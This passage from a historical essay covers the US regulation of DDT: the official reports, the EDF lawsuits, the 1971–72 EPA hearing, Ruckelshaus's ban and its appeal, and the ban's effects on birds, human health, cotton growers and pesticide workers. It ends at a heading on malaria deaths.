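EPA's history says that all four official reports recommended phasing out DDT in an orderly way over a limited period. This overstates at least two of them. The 1963 panel named a goal but gave no period for reaching it. The National Research Council's committee, which reported in May 1969, did not recommend a phase-out.

A summary of that committee's findings appeared in a trade magazine in August 1969, beside an article against DDT by the biologist Charles Wurster, one of EDF's founders. The committee had concluded that residues of some persistent pesticides were harming certain wild species and threatening the existence of others. It thought that existing regulation did not reliably prevent environmental contamination, and that cheap persistent pesticides had slowed the development of alternatives. But it found no evidence that current residues harmed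 human health.

The committee's recommendations were much milder than these findings. It asked for "further and more effective steps" to cut the "needless or inadvertent release" of persistent pesticides, more research, and better monitoring. It also recommended that the government continue the existing system for protecting people and their food. The witness list in the National Academies' edition includes Shell, Velsicol, Geigy and the National Cotton Council, but also the Audubon Society and several of the ecologists who had done the bird research, so the list alone is poor evidence that industry captured the committee.

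The Department responded in July 1969 by halting its own planned use of nine persistent pesticides, including DDT, during a review it expected to take 30 days. A spokesman told the same magazine that the halt was meant to show that the Department was responding to the committee and to conservationists. Senator Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin had introduced a bill to end sales of DDT in the United States after 30 June 1970, but it did not pass. The spokesman said the Department was "categorically" against an across-the-board ban on any pesticide and wanted to decide case by case.

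The fourth report came from a commission that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had appointed under Emil Mrak, a food scientist. In December 1969 the department published the commission's advice to end all DDT uses within two years, except those essential to human health or welfare. The commission also called the evidence that DDT caused cancer in laboratory animals "impressive". Until then, an official who preferred to go slowly could find support in respectable scientific advice, but that became much harder once a government commission had recommended a deadline.

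### The lawsuits, October 1969 to January 1971

On 31 October 1969 EDF and other groups petitioned the Secretary of Agriculture, Clifford Hardin, to cancel every DDT registration and to suspend them all while the cancellation cases ran. In November Hardin issued cancellation notices for four uses. He also announced that he intended to cancel other uses not essential to human health, and invited comments. He did not answer the request for suspension.

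The Environmental Defense Fund (1970) objected that this invitation was "irregular" and had no basis in law. In a February 1970 letter, it still urged scientists to write in because it feared the Department would otherwise hear mainly from pesticide companies.

EDF had also petitioned the health department, which set the legal limits for residues on food, to set the limit for DDT at zero. Five of the individual petitioners were young mothers who were breastfeeding or intended to, and were worried about DDT in their milk. The department rejected the petition because nobody had shown a practical way to remove DDT from crops. It also argued that the Agriculture Department should act first, so that DDT could gradually disappear from the soil before anyone set a zero limit.

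The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled on both petitions on 28 May 1970. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Department of Health, Education and Welfare* (1970), the judges pointed out that on this argument the health department would never have to act, since the DDT would be gone. They ordered it to publish EDF's proposal and start the formal process. EDF had already suggested getting round the practical difficulty by exempting food contaminated by earlier spraying.

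The other ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Hardin* (1970), had wider consequences. The court held that Hardin's silence on suspension amounted to a refusal, and that the environmental groups had the right to bring the case, known as standing. Until then an official could avoid court review by not deciding. The pesticide law let manufacturers demand a hearing but gave the public no explicit right to do so.

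Hardin answered on 29 June 1970. He found that large doses of DDT had caused cancer in test animals, that the effect of small doses on people was unknown, and that DDT was toxic to certain birds, bees and fish. He also saw important benefits in disease control and farming. He concluded that DDT use should continue to fall in an orderly way while the Department studied which uses were essential. In his statement, he refused suspension without mentioning the legal test of imminent hazard.

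The case returned to the court, and responsibility for pesticides passed to EPA while the judges were considering it. On 7 January 1971 they ruled, two to one, that the law required cancellation notices whenever there was a "substantial question" about a pesticide's safety. Hardin's own findings showed that he saw such a question. His further study therefore had to follow the statutory procedure, with a public hearing if a manufacturer asked for one. Judge David Bazelon wrote that if officials held hearings only once they were certain, they would hold them "too seldom and too late in the process".

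The court accepted Hardin's estimate of the probability of harm but left open the possibility that DDT's benefits would justify keeping some uses. It did not decide that DDT was dangerous enough to ban, and on suspension it asked only for a new decision with proper reasons. Even so, Judge Roger Robb dissented. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinions, he thought his colleagues were "undertaking to manage the Department of Agriculture" in a matter the law had left to the Secretary. EPA issued the remaining notices that month, and the dispute went to a scientific committee and a federal hearing.

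### Which explanation fits the dates?

Unsettled science explains part of the delay. In 1963 nobody had linked DDE to thin eggshells, and a careful official could reasonably have thought that tighter rules on spraying would be enough. The historian Thomas Dunlap, in *DDT: Scientists, Citizens, and Public Policy* (1981), emphasizes the growth of this research and the hearings in which scientists learned to present it. His account fits the late 1960s well.

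Scientific uncertainty does not explain why the Department of Agriculture issued no cancellation notice until 1967, or why it took a court order to extend the notices to cotton. Presidential advisers had named the elimination of persistent pesticides as the goal in 1963, and after 1964 the law required only a substantial question about safety, not proof of harm, to issue a notice. The judges whose order led to the notices of January 1971 relied on findings that Agriculture Secretary Clifford Hardin had already made, not on a new experiment. EPA then banned DDT without resolving the greatest uncertainty, whether it caused cancer in people.

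The chemical industry tried to spread doubt. Velsicol, which made two of the insecticides Carson attacked, warned her publisher of legal trouble before *Silent Spring* appeared, Monsanto circulated a parody about a world without pesticides, and the industry's trade association paid for a publicity campaign. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's history of organised efforts to discredit inconvenient science, covers DDT, but mainly a campaign decades after the ban, in which free-market groups blamed Carson for malaria deaths. The book is therefore weaker support for the idea that manufactured doubt delayed the ban.

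Some of DDT's defenders also had serious arguments. Wayland Hayes, who had run the prison study, warned that a ban would be "disastrous" for malaria control abroad. The biochemist Thomas Jukes pointed to India, where annual malaria cases had fallen from 75 million to fewer than 100,000 during a spraying programme. These were good reasons to protect public health uses and exports, but not to keep spraying American cotton. Another difficulty, which Frederick Rowe Davis describes in *Banned* (2014), was that some of the insecticides ready to replace DDT were far more poisonous to the people who handled them.

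Businesses were also divided over DDT. Elena Conis's *How to Sell a Poison* (2022) examines the commercial interests on both sides, including tobacco companies that worried about residues in their leaf. DDT was an old, cheap product, and by 1971 only one American company, Montrose, still made the basic chemical. The industry had little left to earn from DDT, so it probably fought partly to avoid a precedent that could be used against its newer products.

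The Department of Agriculture's double role explains more, especially between 1964 and 1969. The Department existed to help farmers produce, and it also decided which pesticides they could buy. Christopher Bosso's *Pesticides and Politics* (1987) describes a small circle of Department officials, farm-state congressmen and chemical companies that controlled pesticide policy until outsiders forced their way in. Jamie Whitten of Mississippi, who chaired the House subcommittee that controlled the Department's budget, wrote a book defending pesticides. EPA's *The Guardian*, a history of the agency's first years, says that the Agriculture Department's pesticide programme often worked to thwart the health department's.

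Critics inside the government said much the same at the time. In 1968 Congress's auditors reported that the Department had referred no violators of the pesticide law for prosecution in thirteen years. In November 1969 the House Committee on Government Operations published *Deficiencies in Administration of Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act*. In a passage that the D.C. Circuit later quoted, the committee found that officials had apparently believed they needed "positive evidence of hazard" before cancelling a registration, when a lack of adequate assurance of safety was enough. The Department was in effect still accepting a burden of proof that Congress had removed five years earlier.

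Still, a conflict of interest cannot be the whole explanation. Neither the health department nor EPA had a duty to promote farming, yet the health department also turned EDF away, and EPA also refused to suspend DDT in 1971. The Department of Agriculture had supported the 1964 reform and had nearly stopped its own DDT spraying.

The rule that kept products on sale during a dispute explains the last part of the delay best. Seventeen months passed between EPA's notices and its final order in June 1972, and the order took effect only at the end of that year. The New Republic reported a similar delay with the weedkiller 2,4,5-T, whose makers had protested against restrictions in May. Five months later, the Department had not yet formed the advisory committee to hear them. The rule cannot directly explain the years before anyone issued a notice, but it may have discouraged officials from issuing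 one, since each notice could lead to a long case while sales continued.

The dates suggest that the Department's reluctance was the main cause of delay in the middle of the decade, and the contest procedure was the main cause at the end. The reluctance was so effective because nobody outside the Department could challenge it. Once the appeals court let EDF do so in May 1970, notices for every remaining use followed within eight months.

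The timing of bans in other countries provides a rough check on these explanations. Hungary banned DDT in 1968, and Norway and Sweden restricted it severely from 1970. Britain, where Ratcliffe had discovered the thin eggshells, relied for years on voluntary agreements with manufacturers and banned DDT only in 1984. New Zealand waited until 1989. The same research was available to all of them, so the state of the science cannot explain a spread of two decades. Nor can an American department with two conflicting jobs, and by this comparison the United States was fairly quick. The cost of giving up DDT may have mattered more. Hungary, Norway and Sweden had no large cotton crop to protect, while American officials left cotton until last.

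## How did one hearing lead to two opposite decisions?

EPA sent out cancellation notices for every remaining use of DDT on 15 January 1971, but companies could legally sell it for most of those uses until the end of 1972. In April 1972 Edmund Sweeney, the hearing examiner who had listened to seven months of testimony, recommended keeping almost all of the uses. Seven weeks later William Ruckelshaus, the head of EPA, used the same hearing record to end almost all of them.

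### Why DDT stayed on sale

Only a suspension could have stopped sales while the case ran. The D.C. Circuit had asked for a new, properly explained decision on suspension. EPA published its reasons on 18 March 1971 and again concluded that suspension was unnecessary.

The legal test was probably the main obstacle. A suspension required an imminent hazard, a term that Congress defined only in 1972. *Regulation of Pesticides by the Environmental Protection Agency* (Spector, 1975) explains that, under the new definition, a hazard was imminent if unreasonable harm was likely during the time a cancellation case would take. This test suited DDT poorly because one more season of spraying was unlikely to cause an emergency, but it would add to the DDT that remained in soil and rivers for years. Under such a test, a persistent chemical can avoid suspension every year while the damage builds up.

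EDF went back to court. In September 1971 the judges told EPA to reconsider, but it reached the same conclusion. In December the judges in effect gave the agency until 15 April 1972 to hold meaningful proceedings.

The notices did not visibly slow sales. According to figures in Ruckelshaus's opinion, which EPA reprinted in its 1975 review, Montrose shipped about 8.8 million pounds of DDT to American buyers in the first seven months of 1971. That was roughly three-quarters of its domestic sales for all of 1970, just under 12 million pounds. Shipments were probably concentrated around the cotton season, so the yearly rate may not have risen. The Department of Agriculture put domestic use in 1970 at more than twice Montrose's figure, but Ruckelshaus would not accept the department's estimate without further explanation.

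The makers of two related insecticides, aldrin and dieldrin, got a longer reprieve than DDT's makers. In the same month, March 1971, EPA refused to suspend either product. Their cancellation case was still running more than three years later, and by then companies had sold another 225 million pounds of formulated product, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974).

### The scientific committee

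Most of the companies that objected to the notices asked for a public hearing. Montrose and the Crop King Company of Yakima, Washington, asked for a scientific advisory committee, and Ruckelshaus appointed seven scientists from a list supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. James Hilton, a pharmacologist at the University of Texas, chaired the committee.

The DDT Advisory Committee (1971) reported on 9 September. It relied on the two federal reports of 1969 for older research and concentrated on new measurements. The DDT and DDE in an average American's daily food had fallen from 0.041 milligrams in 1966 to 0.015 in 1970, but the share of food samples with detectable DDT had risen from 38 to 56 percent over roughly the same period. DDT in people's body fat fell from 1.53 to 1.15 parts per million between 1968 and 1970, while DDE stayed at about 4.1.

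The committee thought residues in food were now close to balance with the DDT already in the environment, so new restrictions would not lower them quickly. This could support waiting, because a ban would bring little relief for years, or acting soon, because the effects of each further year of use would take a long time to undo.

Montrose had asked for an independent scientific opinion. The committee confirmed the hazards of DDT and recommended either suspension or a rapid reduction in use, which was stronger action than EPA was willing to take.

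### The hearing

The hearing lasted from August 1971 to March 1972. By EPA's count, 125 expert witnesses testified and the transcript ran to 9,312 pages. The parties also submitted 365 exhibits.

Thirty-one companies that mixed and sold DDT products defended their registrations as a group. The Department of Agriculture joined them, partly because one of its own divisions held DDT registrations. Eli Lilly defended a prescription treatment for lice, and H. P. Cannon & Son wanted to keep using DDT on its crops. EPA's own Pesticides Office and EDF opposed the registrations. The Sierra Club, the National Audubon Society and the chemical industry's trade association also took part.

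Under the rules of the time, the companies presented their case first. Their lawyers argued that DDT had a long safety record, that nobody had adequately proved chronic harm to people or animals, and that any environmental damage came from careless overuse in earlier years. EPA and EDF replied that label instructions could not control a chemical that evaporates, washes off fields and collects in fat.

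Sweeney excluded testimony about fishermen who had lost money because they could not sell contaminated fish. He also excluded a DDT study that a National Academy of Sciences committee had done for EPA, apparently the Hilton committee's report, even though EPA's lawyers had offered to produce a committee member for cross-examination. Ruckelshaus later called both exclusions mistakes, but said he had reached his own conclusions without relying on the committee's findings.

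### Sweeney's recommendation

In findings issued on 25 April 1972, Sweeney recommended that EPA withdraw the cancellation notices for everything except mothproofing by civilians and a fruit spray made from DDD, a close relative of DDT. *The DDT Finale* (1972), a trade-magazine editorial that welcomed his report, quotes him contrasting the "skimpy evidence of risk" with well-documented proof of DDT's benefits.

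*Ruckelshaus, Sweeney and DDT* (2007) shows that Sweeney's findings were mixed, though people who defend DDT today often quote him as finding it harmless. Jim Easter, the blogger who wrote it, is openly hostile to DDT's modern defenders, but he tracked down the 173 typewritten pages and gives page numbers for what he quotes. In his findings of fact, Sweeney accepted that DDT becomes concentrated in living things, passes along food chains, can harm beneficial animals, and can harm fish when people apply it directly to water. But in his conclusions of law, he held that DDT was not a cancer hazard to people and that the uses at issue did not harm fish, birds or other wildlife.

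Whether DDT causes cancer is a question of fact, and Ruckelshaus complained that Sweeney had presented his answers to the main factual questions as conclusions of law.

### Who had to prove what

The pesticide law treated a product as "misbranded", and so open to cancellation, if it injured people, other vertebrates, useful invertebrates or plants when used as directed. A literal reading would rule out nearly every insecticide, since few kill only their targets. EPA and the courts therefore read the law as requiring a balance between risks and benefits.

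Ruckelshaus then separated two duties that lawyers often confuse. EPA had the duty to go forward, which meant producing evidence of risk and, where it relied on a substitute, evidence that the substitute existed. Once EPA had done so, the companies had the duty to persuade. They could rebut the evidence of risk, show that a particular use was too small to matter, or show that the benefits were worth the risk. The companies lost if the evidence on the final question was evenly balanced.

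By Easter's account, Sweeney found that DDT's users and the Department of Agriculture had shown by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, as more likely than not) that the chemical's usefulness outweighed its harm. But on some questions he treated a lack of proof against DDT as a point in its favour. EPA's Pesticides Office and EDF both objected to how he had applied the burden of proof.

The table compares the two men's conclusions on the four main subjects.

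| Subject | Sweeney, April 1972 | Ruckelshaus, June 1972 | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Not a cancer hazard to people | A potential cause of cancer in people | Burden of proof and acceptable risk |
| Wildlife | DDT can do harm, but the uses at issue do not | DDT does harm, and more use adds to it | What EPA had to prove; also the facts about eggshells |
| Benefits | Great enough to outweigh the harm | Not needed for an adequate supply of cotton at a reasonable cost | Facts, on thin evidence |
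| Substitutes | Cut use on cotton once effective replacements exist | Replacements already exist for nearly all crops | Facts, and which risks are worse |

### Cancer

Both men had evidence from the same mouse experiments, and neither had proof that DDT had given anyone cancer. Jesse Steinfeld, the Surgeon General, testified that he had no information to justify calling DDT a cause of cancer in people, and that he could not call it an imminent health hazard. But most of the cancer research specialists who testified, including Umberto Saffiotti of the National Cancer Institute, thought the mouse tumours were a sign that DDT might cause cancer.

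Ruckelshaus sided with the specialists. He gave less weight to two witnesses for the companies, Drs Loomis and Butler, because they knew about tumours and their treatment but did not specialise in research on what causes cancer. He thought Steinfeld had been speaking about immediate health needs, not the effects of decades of exposure. He was also not reassured by the studies of prisoners and factory workers, which could not have shown that DDT was safe.

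Ruckelshaus did not claim that DDT caused cancer in people, and he called the possibility "remote and unquantifiable". But he thought that possibility was enough to require some clear public benefit from using DDT, and to prefer another chemical if it could do the job without the same warning sign. Sweeney wanted stronger evidence before he would count a cancer risk against DDT at all. More testimony of the same kind would probably not have led them to agree, because they disagreed about what to do when proof is missing.

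### Wildlife

Sweeney and Ruckelshaus reached opposite conclusions, but both accepted that DDT could harm wildlife. Sweeney objected that nobody had connected this harm to the particular uses under review. He found no evidence that DDT was the only cause of falling bird populations, and none that directly linked the uses still permitted to damage to birds.

Ruckelshaus answered that the law did not require such evidence for a chemical that lasts for years and travels. Once DDT has left a field, it is almost impossible to tell which farmer's DDT reached a particular falcon. Under Sweeney's approach, every use of a widespread pollutant could stay legal, even if together they did serious damage. Ruckelshaus had the better argument here, but the same reasoning could justify banning a use that adds almost nothing to the total. He partly allowed for this by letting users argue that their use was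 too small to matter.

Ruckelshaus and the companies disagreed about the facts on eggshells. The companies argued that the laboratory doses were exaggerated and that the statistical link between DDE and thin shells in the wild was too weak. Their main witness against the bird researchers was a graduate student with limited training in statistics. Joseph Hickey, Robert Risebrough and Tom Cade, who had done much of the research, were on the other side. Ruckelshaus considered the feeding experiments, museum shells and field measurements together. He did not need to rely on the burden of proof, because he found that a preponderance of the evidence showed that DDE thins eggshells.

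### Benefits and substitutes

Many of the benefits Sweeney praised came from DDT's use against disease. Ruckelshaus also kept DDT available for that purpose, so in practice they disagreed mainly about cotton. Sweeney thought DDT use on cotton was falling and should fall further as replacements became available, but that the evidence did not yet justify a ban.

Ruckelshaus saw little need to wait. Farmers were treating less than a fifth of the cotton acreage with DDT, and cotton was still a viable crop in Arkansas and Texas, where DDT use had declined. Some testimony suggested that alternatives to DDT would cost no more and might cost less. Pests could become resistant to the alternatives, but some were already becoming resistant to DDT.

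The evidence on DDT's benefits was the weakest part of Ruckelshaus's case. He acknowledged that the hearing had produced much less evidence about benefits than about dangers, and that none of the parties had described the economics of growing cotton in any detail. This gap probably hurt the companies more than EPA, because they had to show that the benefits justified the risk. But Ruckelshaus still ended DDT's largest use, on cotton, without a good estimate of the cost.

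Sweeney wanted to keep the uses of DDT that the Department of Agriculture considered "essential". Ruckelshaus pointed out that the parties had agreed only that this was the Department's opinion, not that the crops involved would fail without DDT.

The main replacement was methyl parathion, which breaks down much faster than DDT but is far more dangerous to the people who spray it. Ruckelshaus accepted this but still preferred it, reasoning that training could reduce the danger to farm workers, while even careful farmers could not recover DDT that had left their fields. He also did not think a farmer should be able to avoid the consequences of his own carelessness by exposing everyone else to a lasting hazard. He had to judge which risks were worse and who should bear them, because chemistry could not settle either question.

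### What the order allowed

Ruckelshaus signed the order on 14 June 1972 but delayed its effect until 31 December so that officials could teach farmers to handle methyl parathion safely. Farmers could therefore use DDT for one more growing season.

Ruckelshaus left several uses open. Public health and quarantine officials could still use DDT, because he thought they, like doctors, needed a choice of remedies. He required a label limiting it to official use, since users had previously counted the control of mere nuisances as a "health" use. Doctors could still prescribe it for lice. Companies could still export it, and he repeated an earlier promise that EPA would not regulate the "felt necessities" of other countries.

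He also made a temporary exception for three minor farm uses, on onions, stored sweet potatoes and sweet peppers, because he was not sure that substitutes would work. Growers could keep a use if they showed that its loss would cause a shortage and that continuing it would not put undue stress on the environment. But EPA cancelled the last farm registrations on 16 April 1973 and turned down a new application for stored sweet potatoes, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use* (1973).

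### Did Ruckelshaus override the science?

Critics have accused Ruckelshaus of banning DDT for political reasons against the evidence. Steven Milloy, a writer who defends DDT, drew on material from the entomologist J. Gordon Edwards and wrote that Ruckelshaus "ignored the decision of his own administrative law judge", the later title for a hearing examiner. But Sweeney had only made a recommendation, and the law left the decision to Ruckelshaus. Ruckelshaus also addressed the recommendation in his opinion, setting out Sweeney's main conclusions and the companies' arguments and explaining where he disagreed.

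EPA's role as both a party to the case and its judge is a better reason for suspicion. Its Pesticides Office argued against DDT, lost before Sweeney and objected to his report, and then Ruckelshaus, the head of the same agency, decided who was right. He had not heard the witnesses. He worked from the hearing record, written briefs, a day of oral argument and summaries of the evidence prepared specially for him. Montrose later sued to see those summaries.

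This arrangement was lawful, but EPA came to see some risk in it. During the later aldrin and dieldrin case, Ruckelshaus's successor, Russell Train, wanted to protect the integrity of his own final decision, so he gave his deputy the power to order suspensions.

None of this is evidence of a political motive. Ruckelshaus gave reasons that fit the record, and he had twice refused to suspend DDT when environmental groups wanted him to. His decision was political only in the sense that an appointed official had to choose how much unproven risk the public should accept. Sweeney's recommendation also depended on that kind of choice.

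### The appeal

Both sides challenged the order in the D.C. Circuit. Coahoma Chemical Company and other DDT producers and users argued that it went too far, while EDF wanted the court to strike down the remaining public health and quarantine uses. The court upheld the whole order on 13 December 1973 in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*, with Judge Malcolm Wilkey (1973) writing for the three judges.

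The law required the court to uphold the order if "substantial evidence" in the whole record supported it. Substantial evidence is enough that a reasonable person could accept the conclusion. It doesn't have to outweigh the evidence on the other side, so the same record can support two opposite decisions.

Wilkey thought that the evidence was often inconsistent and that, although it supported Ruckelshaus's decision, it might also have supported the opposite one. He added that nobody had proved DDT's dangers beyond a reasonable doubt and that the law did not require such proof.

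Under earlier Supreme Court rulings, evidence may look less substantial when an experienced examiner who watched the witnesses has drawn the opposite conclusion, as Sweeney had. Wilkey gave Sweeney's disagreement little weight because the case did not depend on which witnesses seemed honest. He also noted that Sweeney specialized in coal mine accidents and had no particular expertise in the subject. That is a weak reason to prefer Ruckelshaus's reading of the research, because the description came from EPA's own brief and Ruckelshaus was not a scientist either.

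The companies also objected that much of the evidence did not concern cotton in the Southeast. Wilkey held that general evidence about DDT was enough, and so in effect accepted Ruckelshaus's answer to Sweeney on wildlife. Finally, the companies argued that EPA should have prepared a formal environmental impact statement. Wilkey replied that the hearing had considered the same issues, and added that nobody had raised the point until the appeal.

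The ruling is good evidence against the charge that Ruckelshaus had no scientific basis for the ban. It doesn't show that he was right about DDT, because the judges did not weigh the science themselves. They described the case as a problem in administrative law and declined to say whether they would have banned DDT. Wilkey wrote that the companies' evidence might have been enough to uphold a decision to keep DDT on the market.

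## What did the delay cost, and what did the ban cost?

Americans used about 1.35 billion pounds of DDT in the thirty years before the ban, by the EPA's count, and had already used most of it when Carson's book came out. The delay is responsible only for the DDT used after that, and for the harm that DDT did to wildlife and perhaps to people. The ban also hurt cotton growers and the workers who sprayed the substitutes. Its harshest critics blame it for millions of deaths from malaria as well.

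### How much DDT came after the warning

Americans applied roughly 350 to 380 million pounds of DDT between *Silent Spring* and the ban, a little over a quarter of all they ever used. The USDA Economic Research Service's *DDT Used in Farm Production* (1969) puts domestic use at 252 million pounds for the five crop years after the book, each running from October to September. The Department of Agriculture's figures for 1968 to 1972 add 130 million. EPA's regulatory history and *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972), its press release on the eve of the ban, give a much lower figure for the last three of those years, 12 or 13 million pounds a year, which would reduce the total by about 30 million.

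| Year | Used in the United States (million pounds) | Exported (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–59 | 79 | 76 |
| 1961–62 | 67 | 107 |
| 1962–63 | 61 | 114 |
| 1964–65 | 53 | 99 |
| 1966–67 | 40 | 80 |
| 1970 | 12 to 25 | about 70 |
| 1972 | 12 to 24 | about 35 |

Domestic use had started to fall three years before Carson's book. It fell another 40 percent between 1962 and 1967, before the Department issued any cancellation notices. EPA gives four reasons for the long decline: resistant insects, better alternatives, public concern and government restrictions. In 1969 the Department's economists mentioned only the first two, adding that some of the alternatives were cheaper. These causes worked together, and the totals can't be used to work out how much of the fall was due to Carson.

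Resistance was certainly widespread by 1972. Entomologists had reported DDT-resistant bollworms, one of the main cotton pests, in twelve states. According to EPA's 1975 review, that year's national conference on cotton insects recommended DDT against only 3 of 21 pests. Growers who stayed with DDT had also been using more of it per acre. USDA Economic Research Service figures work out at 4.1 pounds per treated acre of cotton in 1964 and 4.8 pounds in 1966, an increase that came mainly from more frequent spraying. This fits Carson's account of resistance, though a bad year for pests could also explain it.

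### Birds

The bald eagle is the best-known recovery. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *America's Bald Eagle Population Continues to Soar* reports a low of 417 known nesting pairs in the lower 48 states in 1963 and more than 71,400 pairs in the latest survey. The first figure is a count of known nests and the second is an estimate for the whole population, so they are not strictly comparable, but no plausible counting error could explain a difference that large.

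The DDT ban explains only part of the eagles' recovery. Their numbers were lowest nine years before the ban, and the Department also credits decades of legal protection and conservation work. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Bald Eagles 2020 Population Report* estimates 316,700 birds, compared with 72,434 in an estimate based on data from 2009. By 2009 the ban was almost forty years old, so the increase since then probably had more to do with how much room eagles had to spread than with DDT.

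Peregrine falcons depended more directly on the ban, and for some of them it came too late. In 1964 biologists visited 133 former peregrine nesting sites in the eastern United States and the Maritime Provinces of Canada and found no active nests, according to the Federal Register (1999). By 1970 there were 39 known pairs in the lower 48 states, none of them east of the Mississippi, and 80 or 90 percent of the western birds were gone too, according to The Peregrine Fund's *peregrine falcon delisted*. The North American count kept falling until 1975, when it reached 324 nesting pairs, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *The Peregrine Falcon is Back!* (1999).

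The eastern peregrines could not recover without help because none were left to breed. Tom Cade of Cornell University, one of the bird researchers on EPA's side at the hearing, asked falconers to give up their few remaining birds for a breeding programme. By then only a handful of peregrines had bred in captivity, and nobody had successfully released their young to breed in the wild. By the late 1990s there were at least 205 pairs in the East and Midwest and 1,388 in Alaska, Canada and the West, according to *Endangered and threatened species*, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's proposal to end the bird's federal protection. The Service removed that protection in August 1999.

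The peregrine's recovery in the east needed both the ban and the breeding programme. If DDE levels had stayed high, released birds would have laid thin-shelled eggs, and clean food alone could not have brought peregrines back to states that had none. The new eastern population descends from captive stock, and the wild population that had nested on those cliffs is extinct.

Ospreys recovered without being reintroduced, at least around Long Island. EPA's 1975 review reports that the number of young leaving the nest there rose from 4 to 26 a year as DDE residues fell. The same review found that eggshells in general were returning towards normal thickness within three years of the ban. This was quick for such a persistent chemical, but use had been falling for over a decade by then, so the birds were already taking in less DDT before the ban took effect.

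The brown pelican came off the federal endangered list in 2009, but its recovery is weaker evidence that the farm ban helped, at least in California. The pelicans whose nests failed on Anacapa Island in 1969 had been eating fish contaminated mainly by a factory's waste, and stopping the discharge probably did more for them than ending DDT use on farms.

### People

The evidence that DDT harms people is stronger than it was in 1972 but still much weaker than the evidence that it harms birds. In 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer classified DDT as probably carcinogenic to humans, one step below its category for confirmed carcinogens.

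The most worrying results come from California, where researchers kept blood samples that women in the Oakland area gave during pregnancy between 1959 and 1967, when DDT use was still high. Decades later, Barbara Cohn and colleagues compared the samples of women who had developed breast cancer with those of women who had not. They found a higher risk among women with high DDT levels who had been girls when it came into general use. In 2015 they reported that daughters whose mothers had the highest levels of one form of DDT during pregnancy were nearly four times as likely to have developed breast cancer by their early fifties as daughters whose mothers had the lowest. The historian Elena Conis told The New Republic that the granddaughters also seem to have more risk factors for the disease.

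These studies improve on earlier ones because they used blood drawn at the time of exposure, not from patients who were already ill. But the result for daughters is based on only about a hundred cases, so the true increase in risk could be much smaller or larger than fourfold. All the families came from one area, and something else associated with DDT exposure might explain part of the difference. Studies that measured DDE in adult women around the time of diagnosis have mostly found no link to breast cancer. Both findings could be right if exposure matters most before birth and in childhood, but few other research groups have stored blood from the years needed to check this.

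An earlier ban could not have protected the girls exposed to DDT in the 1940s and 1950s. Most of the Oakland pregnancies also came too early, since even a quick ban would have taken a few years to lower the amount of DDT in food. An earlier ban would have helped children born in the late 1960s and early 1970s. If the Californian result is right, their exposure may be the largest harm from the delay, since it involved tens of millions of births, but it is also the least certain.

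### Cotton growers

EPA's 1975 review supplied the estimate of farmers' costs that the hearing had lacked. By comparing spending in 1971–72 with spending in 1973–74, EPA concluded that the ban had raised the cost of growing cotton by about $7.75 million a year, $6.1 million of it for chemicals and the rest for extra spraying. Nationally, the increase was about half a percent of the cost of production, or 2.2 cents a year per American consumer.

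At the hearing, forecasts of the ban's cost ranged from almost nothing to $54.5 million a year. Headley, an economist from the University of Missouri, expected no significant effect. Ridgeway, a witness from Texas, cited a study's estimate of $15 million. Cooke, of the Department of Agriculture, gave the highest figure, assuming that growers would replace DDT with more frequent sprayings of toxaphene and methyl parathion.

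EPA was again judging its own decision. Cotton growers' total spending on insecticides rose from $64.6 million a year to $102.9 million, and EPA's estimate depends on its judgment that the ban caused only about a sixth of that rise. Some substitutes were scarce in those years and prices were climbing. Even if the ban had caused the whole $38.3 million increase, the cost would have been well below the Department's forecast. More seriously, EPA had not yet measured whether growers lost any of their crop, so the estimate covers only what they spent.

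The cost also varied by region, which the national average doesn't show. About $6 million of it fell on the south-eastern states from Maryland and Delaware to Florida, where more than half of cotton farms had used DDT. That came to over $600 a year for each of about 10,000 farms, most of them fairly small. Farms in Mississippi, Alabama and the neighbouring states paid less than $200 each. The loss was significant for south-eastern growers, and it came as cotton prices were falling.

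Growers of the other crops paid about $460,000 more for insecticides in 1973. Only cauliflower had a noticeably lower yield, and nobody had reported using DDT on it in 1971.

After the ban, EPA had to allow DDT in a few cases. It let growers in Washington and Idaho use it against the pea leaf weevil in 1973 and 1974. In 1974, after turning down earlier requests, it let the Forest Service spray north-western forests against the tussock moth, whose caterpillars strip fir trees. The spraying killed nearly all the insects in one stream, and they had not recovered a month later. In 1975 EPA refused Louisiana's request to use 2.25 million pounds of DDT on cotton, according to EPA's history. The exemptions spared growers and forests some of the losses an absolute ban would have caused, but they also led to some further damage.

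### The workers who sprayed the substitutes

Methyl parathion, the main replacement for DDT, is an organophosphate. Organophosphates are insecticides that attack the nervous system and can kill a careless user within hours. Parathion and methyl parathion accounted for 78 percent of the episodes in the accident reports EPA collected for 1972 and 1973.

But most cotton growers who used DDT were already handling methyl parathion. They usually bought DDT ready-mixed with it and with toxaphene, and after the ban many of them bought the same mixture without the DDT. The ban added to a danger that was already growing. Growers had been moving to organophosphates for years, and the amount of methyl parathion they put on cotton rose from 8.8 million pounds in 1964 to 23 million in 1971, when DDT was still legal.

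The ban probably did add to the risk of accidents, because growers in the south-east sprayed more often without DDT. The average number of treatments in a season rose from about 10 to 13, and each one was another chance for an accident. EPA and the Department of Agriculture ran a training programme called Project Safeguard, aimed mainly at small cotton farms in the South. EPA spent about $2 million on it. In 1974 EPA also issued rules that kept unprotected workers out of fields for 48 hours after spraying with the most toxic chemicals.

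In its 1975 review, EPA found no sign of a sharp increase in poisonings, but it acknowledged that the data were too poor for a proper assessment. The best records came from California and Florida, which had used little DDT, and the national reports could not show how many accidents involved each crop or chemical. A moderate rise in poisonings among southern farm workers could have gone unnoticed, and nobody can now say how large any such rise was.

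Toxaphene was a poor replacement for a different reason. It was safer to handle than methyl parathion, but like DDT it was a persistent chlorinated insecticide, and it had killed the fish-eating birds at Tule Lake. EPA did not cancel most of its uses until 1982, so for ten years it offset part of the benefit of removing DDT.

### Did the ban cause millions of malaria deaths?

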